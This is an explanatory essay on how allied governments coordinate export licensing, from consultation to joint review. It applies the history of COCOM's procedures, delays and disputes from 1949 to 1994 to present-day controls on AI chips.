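# Allied coordination of export controls: consultation, joint licence review and the COCOM precedent, applied to AI chips

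## What an export licence is, and how governments can coordinate licensing

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer, often with conditions on its use. An item needs a licence mainly when it is on a control list, which covers goods, software and technology. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Machine tools and encryption equipment are long-standing examples. In October 2022 the United States added AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models, to its list. Most trade needs no licence. In 2024 the dual-use trade that European Union governments authorised came to 3% of the Union's goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

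Few such technologies come from one country alone, and governments that supply the same one can coordinate in two ways. In consultation, they exchange information and views on controls or licences, but each makes its own final decision. In joint licence review, they examine an application together, and the sale goes ahead only if the group approves it under its decision rule. The United States and its Cold War allies used joint licence review for sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items without joint licence review.

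### One application, from exporter to decision

A US company with an order for AI chips from a data-centre operator abroad must first find out whether the product is on the US control list. Each entry on the list has a code, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the two that matter for advanced AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, which are both based on performance thresholds. Whether the company needs a licence can also depend on the buyer and the intended use. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, separates controls on listed items from controls on particular buyers and on particular uses. For controls on buyers, the United States keeps a register of foreign companies and institutions called the Entity List. Controls on uses can apply to goods that are not on any list.

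The company then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. BIS's *Part 750*, a part of the US export regulations, sets out the procedure. Once BIS has registered a complete application, it has nine days to approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, return it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal. If they recommend refusal, they must give reasons and a legal basis. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, which votes by majority, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary,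 and finally to the President. The whole process may take at most 90 days, excluding time spent on some steps, such as checks on the buyer or a request to the buyer's government for assurances about use.

Joint licence review is routine within a single government. Several departments review the same licence application, and one that objects can hold up the sale until a more senior official overrules it. Governments disagree about whether a foreign government should ever have that power.

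If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse a licence, it tells the exporter in writing why, and lists any changes to the deal that would make it reconsider. The exporter then has 20 days to reply. A licence is generally valid for four years and covers only the items, end use and parties in the application. BIS also caps the quantity and value of goods, but not of software or technology. Some licences carry further conditions, such as requiring the buyer to report, and the exporter must pass these on in writing. BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

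A condition on use does little if the buyer can resell the item. Re-export means sending it from the first foreign country to another, and the United States claims authority over that step too. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter that the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1979, explains that a French firm that wanted to resell a licensed American product abroad had to apply in Washington, just as a US firm would. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) say that the government issuing the first licence should satisfy itself that the buyer does not intend to re-export, or that the buyer's government would control a resale, or else obtain a promise that nobody will resell without its consent. Such paperwork does not show where a chip is a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls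 on AI chips assume somebody can verify end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

US licensing also extends to some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, some items made abroad need a US licence because their makers used US technology or software, or equipment produced with it. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can therefore need a licence from the US government as well as from Taiwan's. CSIS found that no US ally has a meaningful equivalent to this rule.

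### Why governments coordinate, and on what

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives two reasons for coordinating controls, effectiveness and cost. A refusal achieves less if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, though it can still raise the price the buyer pays by reducing supply. Even a sole supplier may need partners to stop re-export. Exporters under strict controls also lose business to foreign rivals, and customers who come to see them as unreliable may build their own industry. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that American controls had harmed the American space industry in this way, though some analysts dispute it. Firm numbers are scarce, and a literature survey in 2000 found estimates of direct losses from US export controls ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of GDP. Both reasons matter less when a government refuses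 a sale chiefly to show disapproval.

Governments can coordinate on the list of exports that need a licence or on decisions about who gets one. Agreeing on a list still leaves those decisions open. The European Union, for example, has a common list of over 1,800 items that binds every member state, but national authorities decide on the licences. The European Commission counted 18,549 individual licences issued and 487 refusals reported in 2024. The Wassenaar Arrangement also works on lists and can change them only by consensus. CSIS says adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Still, governments usually have to agree on the list first. If a supplier country has not listed a machine and has no other control that covers the sale, its exporters do not apply for a licence, so there is no application for governments to discuss.

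Specialists also classify coordinating bodies by membership. In current usage, a multilateral body is open to any state that accepts its conditions and usually has many, diverse members, while a plurilateral body is a closed group whose members have closely related interests. Although COCOM had "multilateral" in its name, Casey notes that it would be classed as plurilateral today. Neither kind has so far rested on legally binding international commitments, so a partner's power to stop a sale has always been political.

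### Degrees of coordination on licences

Arrangements for individual licences run from full independence to a veto for every member:

| Arrangement | Who sees the application | Who can stop the sale | Who bears the blame for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National discretion | The licensing government | The licensing government | The licensing government |
| Notice after the fact | The licensing government; partners learn the result | The licensing government | The licensing government |
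| Consultation before a decision | The licensing government, and partners so far as it shares the case | The licensing government | The licensing government, which can point to its partners' advice |
| No-undercut rule | The government that refused first and the one that now has the order | Strict form: the first refuser. Mild form: the second government, after consulting | Mostly the first refuser |
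| Joint review by majority | All members | Enough members to deny the sale a majority | The group |
| Joint review by unanimity | All members | Any one member | The group in public; the objector among partners |

Under national discretion, each government decides licence applications alone. Under notice after the fact, it still decides alone but tells its partners what it decided. One common form is the denial notification, by which a government tells its partners that it has refused a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) also require a member to report within 60 days if it approves a deal essentially identical to one a partner has already refused. The goods may have shipped by then. The same can happen under a 2026 European Union regulation, which gives member states four weeks to tell each other about licences they have granted for certain goods.

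Consultation before a decision lets partners object while the decision can still change, but it cannot oblige the licensing government to heed them. US law distinguishes consultation from multilateral review. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "consultations" with other governments and "multilateral reviews" of an application under separate headings among the steps that stop the 90-day clock.

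A no-undercut rule is a commitment not to approve a sale that a partner has refused, or not to do so before consulting that partner. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, uses the weaker version. Before licensing an export essentially identical to one that another member has refused, a member must consult that member, but it still makes the decision itself. "Essentially identical" means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. A customer can therefore avoid the rule by ordering through a different company, which counts as a different consignee. The rule also applies only after a member has refused a sale, so it doesn't affect a buyer who goes to the most lenient supplier first.

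If joint review works by majority vote, governments with nothing to sell can outvote a supplier and block its sale, and a sale can be approved over the objection of the member that feels most at risk. COCOM required unanimity, which lets any member block a sale and makes delay easy.

Governments care about being blamed for refusing a licence, because a refusal angers the buyer's government. A supplier that can point to a group decision avoids some of the blame. If China pressed Japan to sell ships, aircraft or machinery of strategic value, the COCOM list offered Japan "a handy rationale for a refusal", according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The list provided this rationale before any partner had voted on a case, so a group with a shared list but no joint review can offer some of the same protection.

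### Two suppliers: an illustration

A small invented example shows when talking is enough. Countries A and B can each sell the same machine to a rival. A lone seller earns 2, and two sellers earn 1 each. Any sale, by one or both, costs each country L in security. The results, with A's first, are:

| | B refrains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −L, 2 − L |
| A sells | 2 − L, −L | 1 − L, 1 − L |

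Suppose L is 3. If B refrains, A gets −1 by selling and 0 by refraining, so A refrains. If B sells, the harm is done whatever A does. A then gets −2 by selling, because it gains a share of the market, and −3 by refraining, so A sells. Each country refrains if it is sure the other will, and sells if it expects the other to sell. If each suspects the other will sell, both could sell and end up with −2. Exchanging information may be enough to prevent this, provided they believe each other.

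Now let L be 1.5. If B refrains, A gets 0.5 by selling rather than 0. If B sells, A gets −0.5 by selling rather than −1.5. A therefore gains by selling whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both sell and end up with −0.5, although both would have preferred 0. Consultation alone fails here, because the incentive to sell remains even if each side describes its intentions candidly. This problem exists for any L between 1 and 2. Above 2, the first case applies. Below 1, both countries are better off if both sell than if neither does.

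In the second case, giving each government a veto keeps both at 0. B loses 1.5 if A sells alone and nothing if it blocks the sale, so B blocks it, and A blocks B's sale for the same reason. Neither would gain by trading approvals, since both would end at −0.5 if both sold. But a government that ignores the veto and sells alone still gains 0.5. The veto therefore helps only if members honour it, and with these numbers that requires that they lose more than 0.5 through retaliation or lost trust if they break it. COCOM could not enforce its decisions, and a member could invoke its national interest and sell against them.

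Real suppliers also face the same choice many times, which makes consultation look more useful than it does in a single round. Suppose each country would respond to one sale by the other by selling in every later round. If L is 1.5, a country that cheats gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off as long as it values the next round more than half as much as the present one. The threat works only if each country finds out what the other has sold. Notice after the fact provides that information, even though it looks weak in a single case.

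### Who supplies AI chips and the machines that make them

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced AI chips sold worldwide, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chipmaking equipment comes chiefly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, with important parts from Germany. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. China has its own AI chips, including Huawei's, so an agreement among the other suppliers would not cover every source.

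The AI chip trade is very concentrated by the standards of export control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one. Because of this concentration, a small group of governments is sufficient for many purposes.

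The two-supplier example fits markets in which American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers compete, but not extreme ultraviolet lithography, where no rival exists to undercut a Dutch refusal. The Netherlands alone forgoes the revenue, and it also faces the threats. As the Dutch moved closer to US controls, China's ambassador Tan Jian warned that China "won't just swallow this", according to CSIS. With L at 1.5, a lone supplier would rather sell. An ally with no competing sale to withhold can try to persuade or compensate the supplier, or veto the sale if the two governments have agreed to a veto. The United States can also use the foreign direct product rule, which does not depend on the other government's consent.

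## COCOM from 1949 to 1979: its founding and its review of licence applications

After the Second World War the United States was the leading supplier of many advanced goods and the only supplier of some, as Casey notes. But its allies were rebuilding their industries and would soon be able to sell the Soviet Union what American firms could not. *Export Controls* (1979), a General Accounting Office audit for the US Congress, reports that American officials recognised in 1948 that their controls would slow Soviet military modernisation only if other industrial countries adopted similar ones. They began talks with the governments receiving Marshall Plan aid, the American money for rebuilding Western Europe.

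Accounts differ on who initiated COCOM. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, credit President Truman, who sent Averell Harriman to Europe to enlist the allies. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment traces COCOM to discussions among the United States, Britain and France, which agreed on a general direction before talks began with other European governments. Britain was already controlling strategic exports before COCOM existed. Siegbert (1949), deputy chief of the Marshall Plan mission in London, reported in January that Britain's own control list covered 101 of the 161 items on the American list of strategic goods. That July a British minister, Noel-Baker, told Canberra that Britain had required licences for such goods since April and was generally keeping them from Eastern Europe (*Noel-Baker to Australian Government*,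 1949). Siegbert was also pressing the British to put the agreed items under control, so Britain was acting at least partly under American pressure.

The founders agreed on the framework in November 1949, and COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same products as the members, stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

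### No treaty and little publicity

COCOM had no treaty or charter and no standing in international law, according to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a declassified summary. Its members had a gentlemen's agreement to follow unanimous decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that anyone had ever written the agreement down. Each government carried out COCOM's decisions through its own licensing law, and only national courts could punish an exporter who ignored them.

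Members had domestic reasons for keeping the arrangement quiet. Several European governments had doubted from the start whether the embargo was legal, and public attention might have forced some of them to leave. In 1979 West German officials still thought that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would have to defend the embargo in open debate. Despite the secrecy, anyone could work out most of COCOM's industrial list by taking the published American control list and removing the items marked as controlled by the United States alone.

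COCOM originally had a political body above it, the Consultative Group, where ministers or their representatives were to meet occasionally to settle questions of principle while the committee handled daily business. According to GAO, the group ceased to exist after France withdrew its forces from NATO's military command and refused to appoint a new chairman. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists then ran the system, and governments took the most sensitive cases to one another directly.

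### The threat to cut off aid

The United States had great leverage over the other founders. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's combined exports to and imports from Eastern Europe were about $1.8 billion. In October 1951 Congress made the threat to withhold aid explicit in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act. The House had approved the bill unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on it.

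The act required the government to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let arms or listed strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. For goods other than arms and atomic materials, the President could continue the aid if stopping it "would clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". He had to report each such decision to Congress with reasons, and review it every quarter. That December the US government sent the rules and a list of embargoed goods to 61 countries that received its aid.

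The United States never cut off any country's aid under the act. This does not prove that the allies complied, because the President had grounds for a waiver if COCOM had approved a sale. The United States could therefore avoid punishing an ally by agreeing to its exception request in Paris. The Office of Technology Assessment thought publicity may have deterred some sales, since the State Department's annual report named the countries, products and values involved.

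This leverage did not last, because by 1955 American aid to Western Europe had fallen to about $2 billion and the region's trade with Eastern Europe had risen to nearly $2.5 billion. Fear of losing aid can explain why governments joined COCOM, but they must have had other reasons to stay, since it continued for almost four more decades. Congress repealed the Battle Act in 1979.

### What the lists covered

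COCOM kept one list of munitions, one of atomic energy items and one of industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the munitions and atomic lists. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. It had three parts:

- List I contained embargoed goods, which members agreed not to sell to communist countries unless COCOM made an exception.
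- List II contained goods that members could sell up to a set quantity or value. A larger sale needed an exception.
- List III contained goods that members could sell freely, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to COCOM.

The American plan combined embargoes and quotas from the beginning. In a message to its missions in Latin America, the U.S. State Department (1950) described talks with Western Europe on a complete embargo for some items and limited exports of others.

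The embargo list grew quickly during the Korean War and then shrank, according to estimates that Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre compiled from national lists and interviews:

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

These numbers are only a rough guide to how strict the controls were, because a single entry could cover one machine or a whole industry. GAO found that one unnamed entry accounted for about half of all export control cases. This was because its definition embargoed nearly everything of its kind and its notes then relaxed the embargo. Counting methods also vary. GAO counted 105 categories on the industrial list in early 1979.

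For several years China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union. During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee to run an embargo on China and North Korea. The United States had wanted Japan to join a new Far Eastern group parallel to the European one. Britain insisted on bringing Japan into the existing structure and said that France and Canada agreed, according to a U.S. State Department document from the preparations. In April 1954 the Consultative Group decided to leave the China controls unchanged, as the American representative Hughes (1954) reported from Paris. When COCOM cut its main list that August, the older, longer list stayed in force for China alongside a list of special China items, according to the CIA's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List (ICEL)* (1954).

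The extra restrictions, known as the China differential, ended in 1957. According to GAO, one member government that year relaxed its controls on one communist country to match those on the others, without its partners' consent. GAO names neither country, but the date and details fit the China differential. The other members believed they had no alternative and went along, although the United States was still giving significant amounts of aid.

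### One request, from application to licence

Suppose in 1977 a factory in Czechoslovakia orders a computer from a French manufacturer. The manufacturer applies to the French authorities for an export licence, and they find the computer on List I. It is too powerful for the simplified procedure, under which France could license spare parts, low-value orders and less powerful listed machines itself and only have to notify COCOM. Across all members, sales of less powerful items under this procedure came to about $100 million a year, half as much as the sales that went through full review.

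If the French government does not want the sale, it refuses the licence and the other members never see the application. Otherwise, its delegation in Paris submits an exception request, asking the other members to let France sell this one item to this one buyer. Their delegations send the request to their capitals, where officials study the machine's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether Czechoslovakia could get something similar outside COCOM.

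Delegates met every week to discuss such requests. The rules called for a decision 18 days after submission, when a member could approve all or part of the sale, object, or reserve its opinion until a later meeting. If there was no decision, the request automatically came up again two weeks later, on day 32. After that, France could extend the discussion a week at a time. Approval had to be unanimous, so an undecided government held up the sale just as an objecting one did. COCOM seems to have had no equivalent of the current American rule that a department that misses its deadline is presumed to have no objection.

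If every member agreed, COCOM advised France that it could go ahead, and France issued the licence under its own law. The buyer usually had to sign a statement about how it would use the machine. Businessmen doubted the value of these statements, since a Western government could do little if a communist factory used the machine differently. One American official said that receiving the statements "makes us feel good", but conceded that they might not achieve much.

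If a member objected, France could drop the sale, offer changes or take the matter up directly with other governments. It could also declare a national interest exception and license the computer anyway. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. This was rare, since COCOM was handling more than a thousand requests a year, but the count does not include every sale that bypassed the committee. A government could decide that an item did not need review at all, or settle the matter privately with its partners. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it approached other governments at the highest level instead of going to COCOM. COCOM relied on exporters and governments to report their own cases, which the CIA considered perhaps the greatest limit on its effectiveness. The most damaging known breaches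 came to light in the 1980s.

### How the United States decided its vote

A request from France first reached the State Department, which sent it to Commerce, Defense, Energy and any other department concerned. If they disagreed, the State Department tried to settle the matter informally or took it to the Economic Defense Advisory Committee, an interdepartmental group with the CIA as adviser. Staff considered the case first, followed by office directors, deputy assistant secretaries and then assistant secretaries. The State Department gave COCOM an American position only after Defense and the other departments concerned had agreed to it.

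The American position therefore also required unanimity among the departments in Washington. By withholding its agreement, one department could hold up a French sale that every other COCOM government had approved, without having to persuade the other departments that the sale was dangerous. GAO concluded that the American review, which had four levels of appeal, was not designed to meet COCOM's 18-day deadline. It also found that some American export control officials did not know the deadline existed.

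The United States often missed these deadlines. In the first half of 1977, it decided 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date and another 31 within the two-week extension. The other 130, nearly two-thirds, took longer. Foreign governments struggled to explain the delays to their exporters, because even the American delegates in Paris sometimes could not find out why their government was taking so long.

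GAO also examined 76 requests that COCOM had resolved in the second half of 1977. The sample included every refusal and withdrawal but only a fifth of the year's approved requests, so its averages overstate how long a typical case took. Approved requests from 1977 that needed no American re-export licence took 28.8 days on average, longer than the 18-day limit but within the 32 days allowed with the automatic extension. The long delays were mostly in contested and older cases. Among refusals, withdrawals and approvals left over from 1976 for which GAO had data, the United States reserved its opinion for an average of 85 days, compared with about two days for the next-slowest member.

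American re-export rules caused further problems. More than a quarter of the requests that other members submitted in 1977 involved goods with American parts or technology, which needed a separate licence from Washington. Contested and older cases of this kind took an average of 287 days, compared with 109 for similar cases without American content. For approved requests from 1977, the difference was only eight days. No other COCOM member required re-export licences, and some partners saw the American rule as a sign of distrust. At least three governments would not consider a firm's application until the firm had obtained the American licence. Some firms began looking for parts elsewhere, and American suppliers lost business as a result.

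In partial defence, American officials said that in five of the cases the United States held for more than 90 days, the original request had contained too little information and the government that submitted it took between 85 and 266 days to supply more. They also suspected that other members were leaving the detailed checking to the United States, which some called "the conscience of COCOM", and letting it take the blame for refusals.

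GAO found that the United States could shorten many of the delays by letting its delegate in Paris approve routine requests. In a trial, the American delegation recommended a decision on each request before Washington had finished its review, and in 25 of 27 cases the recommendation matched the eventual American position. Most other delegates already had the authority to decide requests themselves. American departments mostly agreed to let their delegate approve routine requests with clear precedents, but in early 1979 they were still studying what counted as a clear precedent.

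### What happened to the requests

The Office of Technology Assessment published the results for four years. The approval rate in the last column is the number of approvals divided by approvals and refusals together:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 99% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 99% |
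| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 96% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 96% |

In 1977 COCOM approved 836 of the 867 requests it decided, or 96%. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals. (*Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives 886 approvals for that year in another table, but only 836 fits the total of 867 decisions.) The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. Computers made up most of the trade, with $168 million in approved sales in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment put this at 63% of the total but did not explain which total it meant. Against the $214 million, the share would be 79%.

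COCOM's approval rate cannot show how lenient it was unless we know which cases reached it. Suppose exporters want to make 2,000 sales. A lenient committee would allow 1,900 of them, so if governments submit all 2,000, its approval rate is 95%. A strict committee would allow only 950, but if governments learn what it will accept and submit only the 1,000 most promising cases, its approval rate is also 95%. Governments in COCOM had good reason to select cases this way, since they knew one another's views from years of weekly meetings. Firms that expected a refusal might not have applied at all.

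Counting withdrawn requests as failures lowers the 1977 approval rate to 92%. In 1976 the 36 withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million total for the 884 approved requests. Some buyers may have cancelled, and one or two very large orders may account for most of that value. But small sales clearly had a much better chance of going through than large ones, so the share of requests approved overstates the chances of a large sale.

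COCOM refused 101 requests in the four years. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, none of these came from the United States, which submitted about two-fifths of all requests. In 1977 COCOM approved 100% of American requests and 94% of everyone else's. The United States applied stricter controls of its own before submitting a case, and its partners generally favoured more trade, so we would expect them to have few objections. It submitted so many requests because it led the world in computers. Its partners nonetheless saw a country that blocked their sales while requesting more exceptions than any other member.

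Other governments may have shared the doubts behind the 30 American objections. A government that disliked a sale but valued its relations with the seller could keep quiet once it knew that Washington would object. The published figures do not show how often this happened.

COCOM review also delayed American exporters. A 1976 draft report by a presidential task force found that COCOM approval added an average of 40 days to the processing of most American export cases that needed it.

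### Unanimity could loosen controls or tighten them

A unanimity rule favours whatever is already in force. Members are free to sell a product, including a new one, until it is listed, and any one government can prevent the listing. Once the product is on the list, any one government can block its removal or an exception for a particular buyer.

The United States ran into the first problem whenever it wanted broader controls than its allies would accept. In early 1979 it controlled 38 categories of industrial goods that COCOM did not. American firms needed a licence from Washington to sell these goods, while their competitors in other COCOM countries had no similar obligation. For example, some fluids are used in air conditioning, dry cleaning and uranium enrichment. COCOM removed them from its atomic energy list in 1972 because European producers, including some in communist countries, made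 them widely. The United States put them on its own list instead, and American firms lost sales.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1959 list review, COCOM members agreed to remove five items and add five others, but could not agree on five kinds of electronic equipment. The United States was prepared to relax controls on the two that particularly interested Britain. It considered the other three, which were communications equipment and cable, valuable for Soviet air defence.

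Most of the allies wanted to let members sell the three disputed items for non-strategic use and tell COCOM afterwards. The United States expected governments to interpret that rule so loosely that it would control little. It proposed instead that members consult the group before each sale and go ahead only if the group agreed that the use was non-strategic. The others rejected this because they expected the United States to object to most requests.

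France then refused to accept the compromise on Britain's two items unless the United States also gave way on the other three. The United States would not, and all five items stayed under embargo. France favoured freer trade, but by using its veto as a bargaining tool it blocked a relaxation of controls on two items that even the Americans were willing to accept.

An item could also stay on the list because no government proposed a change in time. For the review that began in 1978, governments made proposals on 82 of the 105 industrial categories, which left the other 23 unchanged for years. American experts had recommended removing one of those 23 because it had limited uses and some communist countries could make it themselves. They completed a draft proposal on 12 May, three weeks before the deadline, but the departments ran out of time to review it and never sent it to Paris.

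The CIA thought that unanimity strengthened COCOM when its members agreed, because every government had accepted each decision. When their interests diverged, any one of them could obstruct the committee. By late 1977 the United States itself warned that no member could impose its view against the common view of the others without putting COCOM's survival in question. COCOM had no means of enforcement, so a veto was reliable only as long as the government it overruled preferred membership to the sale. In 1957 at least one government went ahead without permission, and the rest changed their policy to match.

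### Did the vetoes serve commerce?

A government that reviews its competitors' sales can use its veto to help its own firms, and European officials often accused the United States of doing this. French officials charged more broadly that a country that had not yet developed a product would block a partner's sale until it could offer the product itself. Some critics thought that exception requests gave competitors market intelligence, because each one described a customer, a product and a price. Europeans most often cited two cases as evidence.

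In November 1962 the United States tried to delay the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping its allies from selling large steel pipe to the Soviet bloc. It obtained an embargo through NATO because it knew Britain would block one in COCOM. West Germany, which depended most on American support, made several companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also went on selling pipe. The Soviet Union found other suppliers and expanded its own pipe industry, and the pipeline opened about a year late.

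Many Europeans believed Washington was protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil, but the pipeline also supplied the Red Army in Eastern Europe, so there was a plausible military reason to delay it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the commercial charge might be entirely unfounded. The episode is poor evidence about COCOM's vetoes, because the United States went to NATO to avoid a veto. It does show the risk of one supplier agreeing to hold back when its competitors do not, since German firms lost the orders and the Soviet Union still got the pipe.

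The other case did go through COCOM. In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union agreed on the economic terms for a $600 million nuclear power station at Kaliningrad, which the West German company Kraftwerk Union would build. The Soviet Union would pay partly in electricity. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected in COCOM. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had never accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States also had doubts about selling it nuclear technology at all. West Germany replied that the Soviet Union already had nuclear power technology. But West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared that Washington might stop supplying it.

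West Germany announced in March 1976 that the project was over. The official reason was that the two sides had failed to agree on electricity supplies to West Berlin, but many observers suspected that American objections had ended it. Some suspected a commercial motive, because the American company Westinghouse had beaten Kraftwerk Union to reactor sales in Spain and Yugoslavia and was reportedly interested in the Soviet order too. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, however, that if COCOM blocked a German reactor, Westinghouse would also have a harder time selling one to the Soviet Union. Britain's objection is also hard to explain if the aim was to help Westinghouse. German officials disagreed about whether COCOM had finally approved the project.

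Some Europeans also distrusted American motives. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and in April 1979 he reversed the decision. These Europeans saw the refusal and reversal as a trick to scare off competitors before letting the American firm proceed. Yet the contract eventually went to a French firm, and American officials complained that Europeans criticised strict American controls while taking the orders that American companies had to turn down.

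Neither of the two main cases shows that an American veto served American commercial interests. A better test would compare American objections in markets where American firms were competing and in markets where they were not, but the published figures do not separate the two. The delays have a less sinister explanation, which is that the review system held up American exporters as well as foreign ones. By 1979 Europeans increasingly blamed the delays on American bureaucracy. The suspicion of commercial motives still did damage, because a government that believed the United States was protecting its own companies had less reason to respect an American veto.

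### What the members thought in 1979

The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan. It did not claim a representative sample, but it found the answers strikingly uniform. All three governments wanted to keep military goods from communist countries and said they would do so even without COCOM. They were much less convinced about restricting civilian technology, which they expected the Soviet Union to buy elsewhere if they refused to sell it. Europeans and Japanese generally said that COCOM's disappearance would change things, but not much.

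West German officials considered COCOM necessary. Some thought that without it Japan would be less careful about sales to distant Eastern Europe. The officials complained mainly about the United States, citing its slow re-export licences, rules stricter than COCOM's, and decisions that seemed to depend on human rights conditions in the Soviet Union at the time. They also feared that COCOM might collapse if it began to treat China more leniently than the Soviet Union.

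Japan had built COCOM's embargo list into its own, and no significant Japanese political group was campaigning to leave, but Japanese officials had little enthusiasm for tighter controls. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that as Japanese firms began to compete with American ones in large computers, they would more readily see American objections as a way to protect American markets.

American businessmen had the opposite complaint. They believed that allied governments interpreted the rules loosely, and some suspected those governments of helping their own companies evade controls. They often mentioned French semiconductor technology that had gone to Poland and that American controls would have stopped. Most of their other evidence was anecdotal. Officials in Washington agreed that there were problems but did not want to make COCOM more formal, because they expected the allies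 to resist and feared that pressure for major changes might destroy the organization.

French officials wanted the most far-reaching change. One called COCOM useful as a brake on technology transfer, but others found the procedure burdensome and wanted to "judge for ourselves" how to protect France from the Soviet Union. They proposed replacing the discussion of individual licence applications with general guidelines that each government would apply itself. France could then have sold its computer to the Czechoslovak factory without waiting for US approval. The United States, which in 1977 had objected in all but one of the cases that COCOM refused, would have kept a say in the guidelines but lost its veto over the sale.

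## COCOM from 1980 to 1994: tighter review, illegal sales and dissolution

France did not get its guidelines. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop approving exceptions for Soviet buyers. The new policy covered everything that needed the committee's full approval, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The policy did not cover Eastern Europe, so the Czechoslovak factory could still have bought its French computer if every member agreed. Soviet buyers could still get the less advanced listed goods that each government licensed by itself.

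Under the blanket refusal, the United States no longer had to object to sales to the Soviet Union one by one, and its partners no longer had to wait for an answer. But a company that wanted to sell an advanced machine to a Soviet customer now had nothing to gain from an honest application, because it would be refused.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed an embargo on turnkey projects worth over $100 million, meaning complete factories that the seller hands over ready to run. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, it proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the COCOM list. The allies usually resisted such initiatives, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, another chapter of the 1987 study. They accepted COCOM as a way to limit Soviet military strength but regarded punishing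 Soviet conduct as a separate matter.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

West European firms had signed contracts to help build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. COCOM did not embargo the equipment. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop the firms under American law. It extended its ban on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to the European subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that used American technology.

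The allies resisted, and in December the two sides reached a settlement within NATO: the United States lifted the sanctions in exchange for a thorough review of East-West trade. The National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) concludes that the episode damaged long-standing commercial relationships and contributed to a view of the United States as an unreliable supplier.

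In January 1982, at President Reagan's urging, COCOM held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and further high-level meetings followed in April 1983 and February 1985. Members added robotics, chipmaking equipment, some machine tools and software to the control list. They also ended a ten-year argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones. The National Academies panel attributed this progress to the fact that, despite the pipeline dispute, no ally seriously questioned that advanced Western technology could strengthen Soviet forces.

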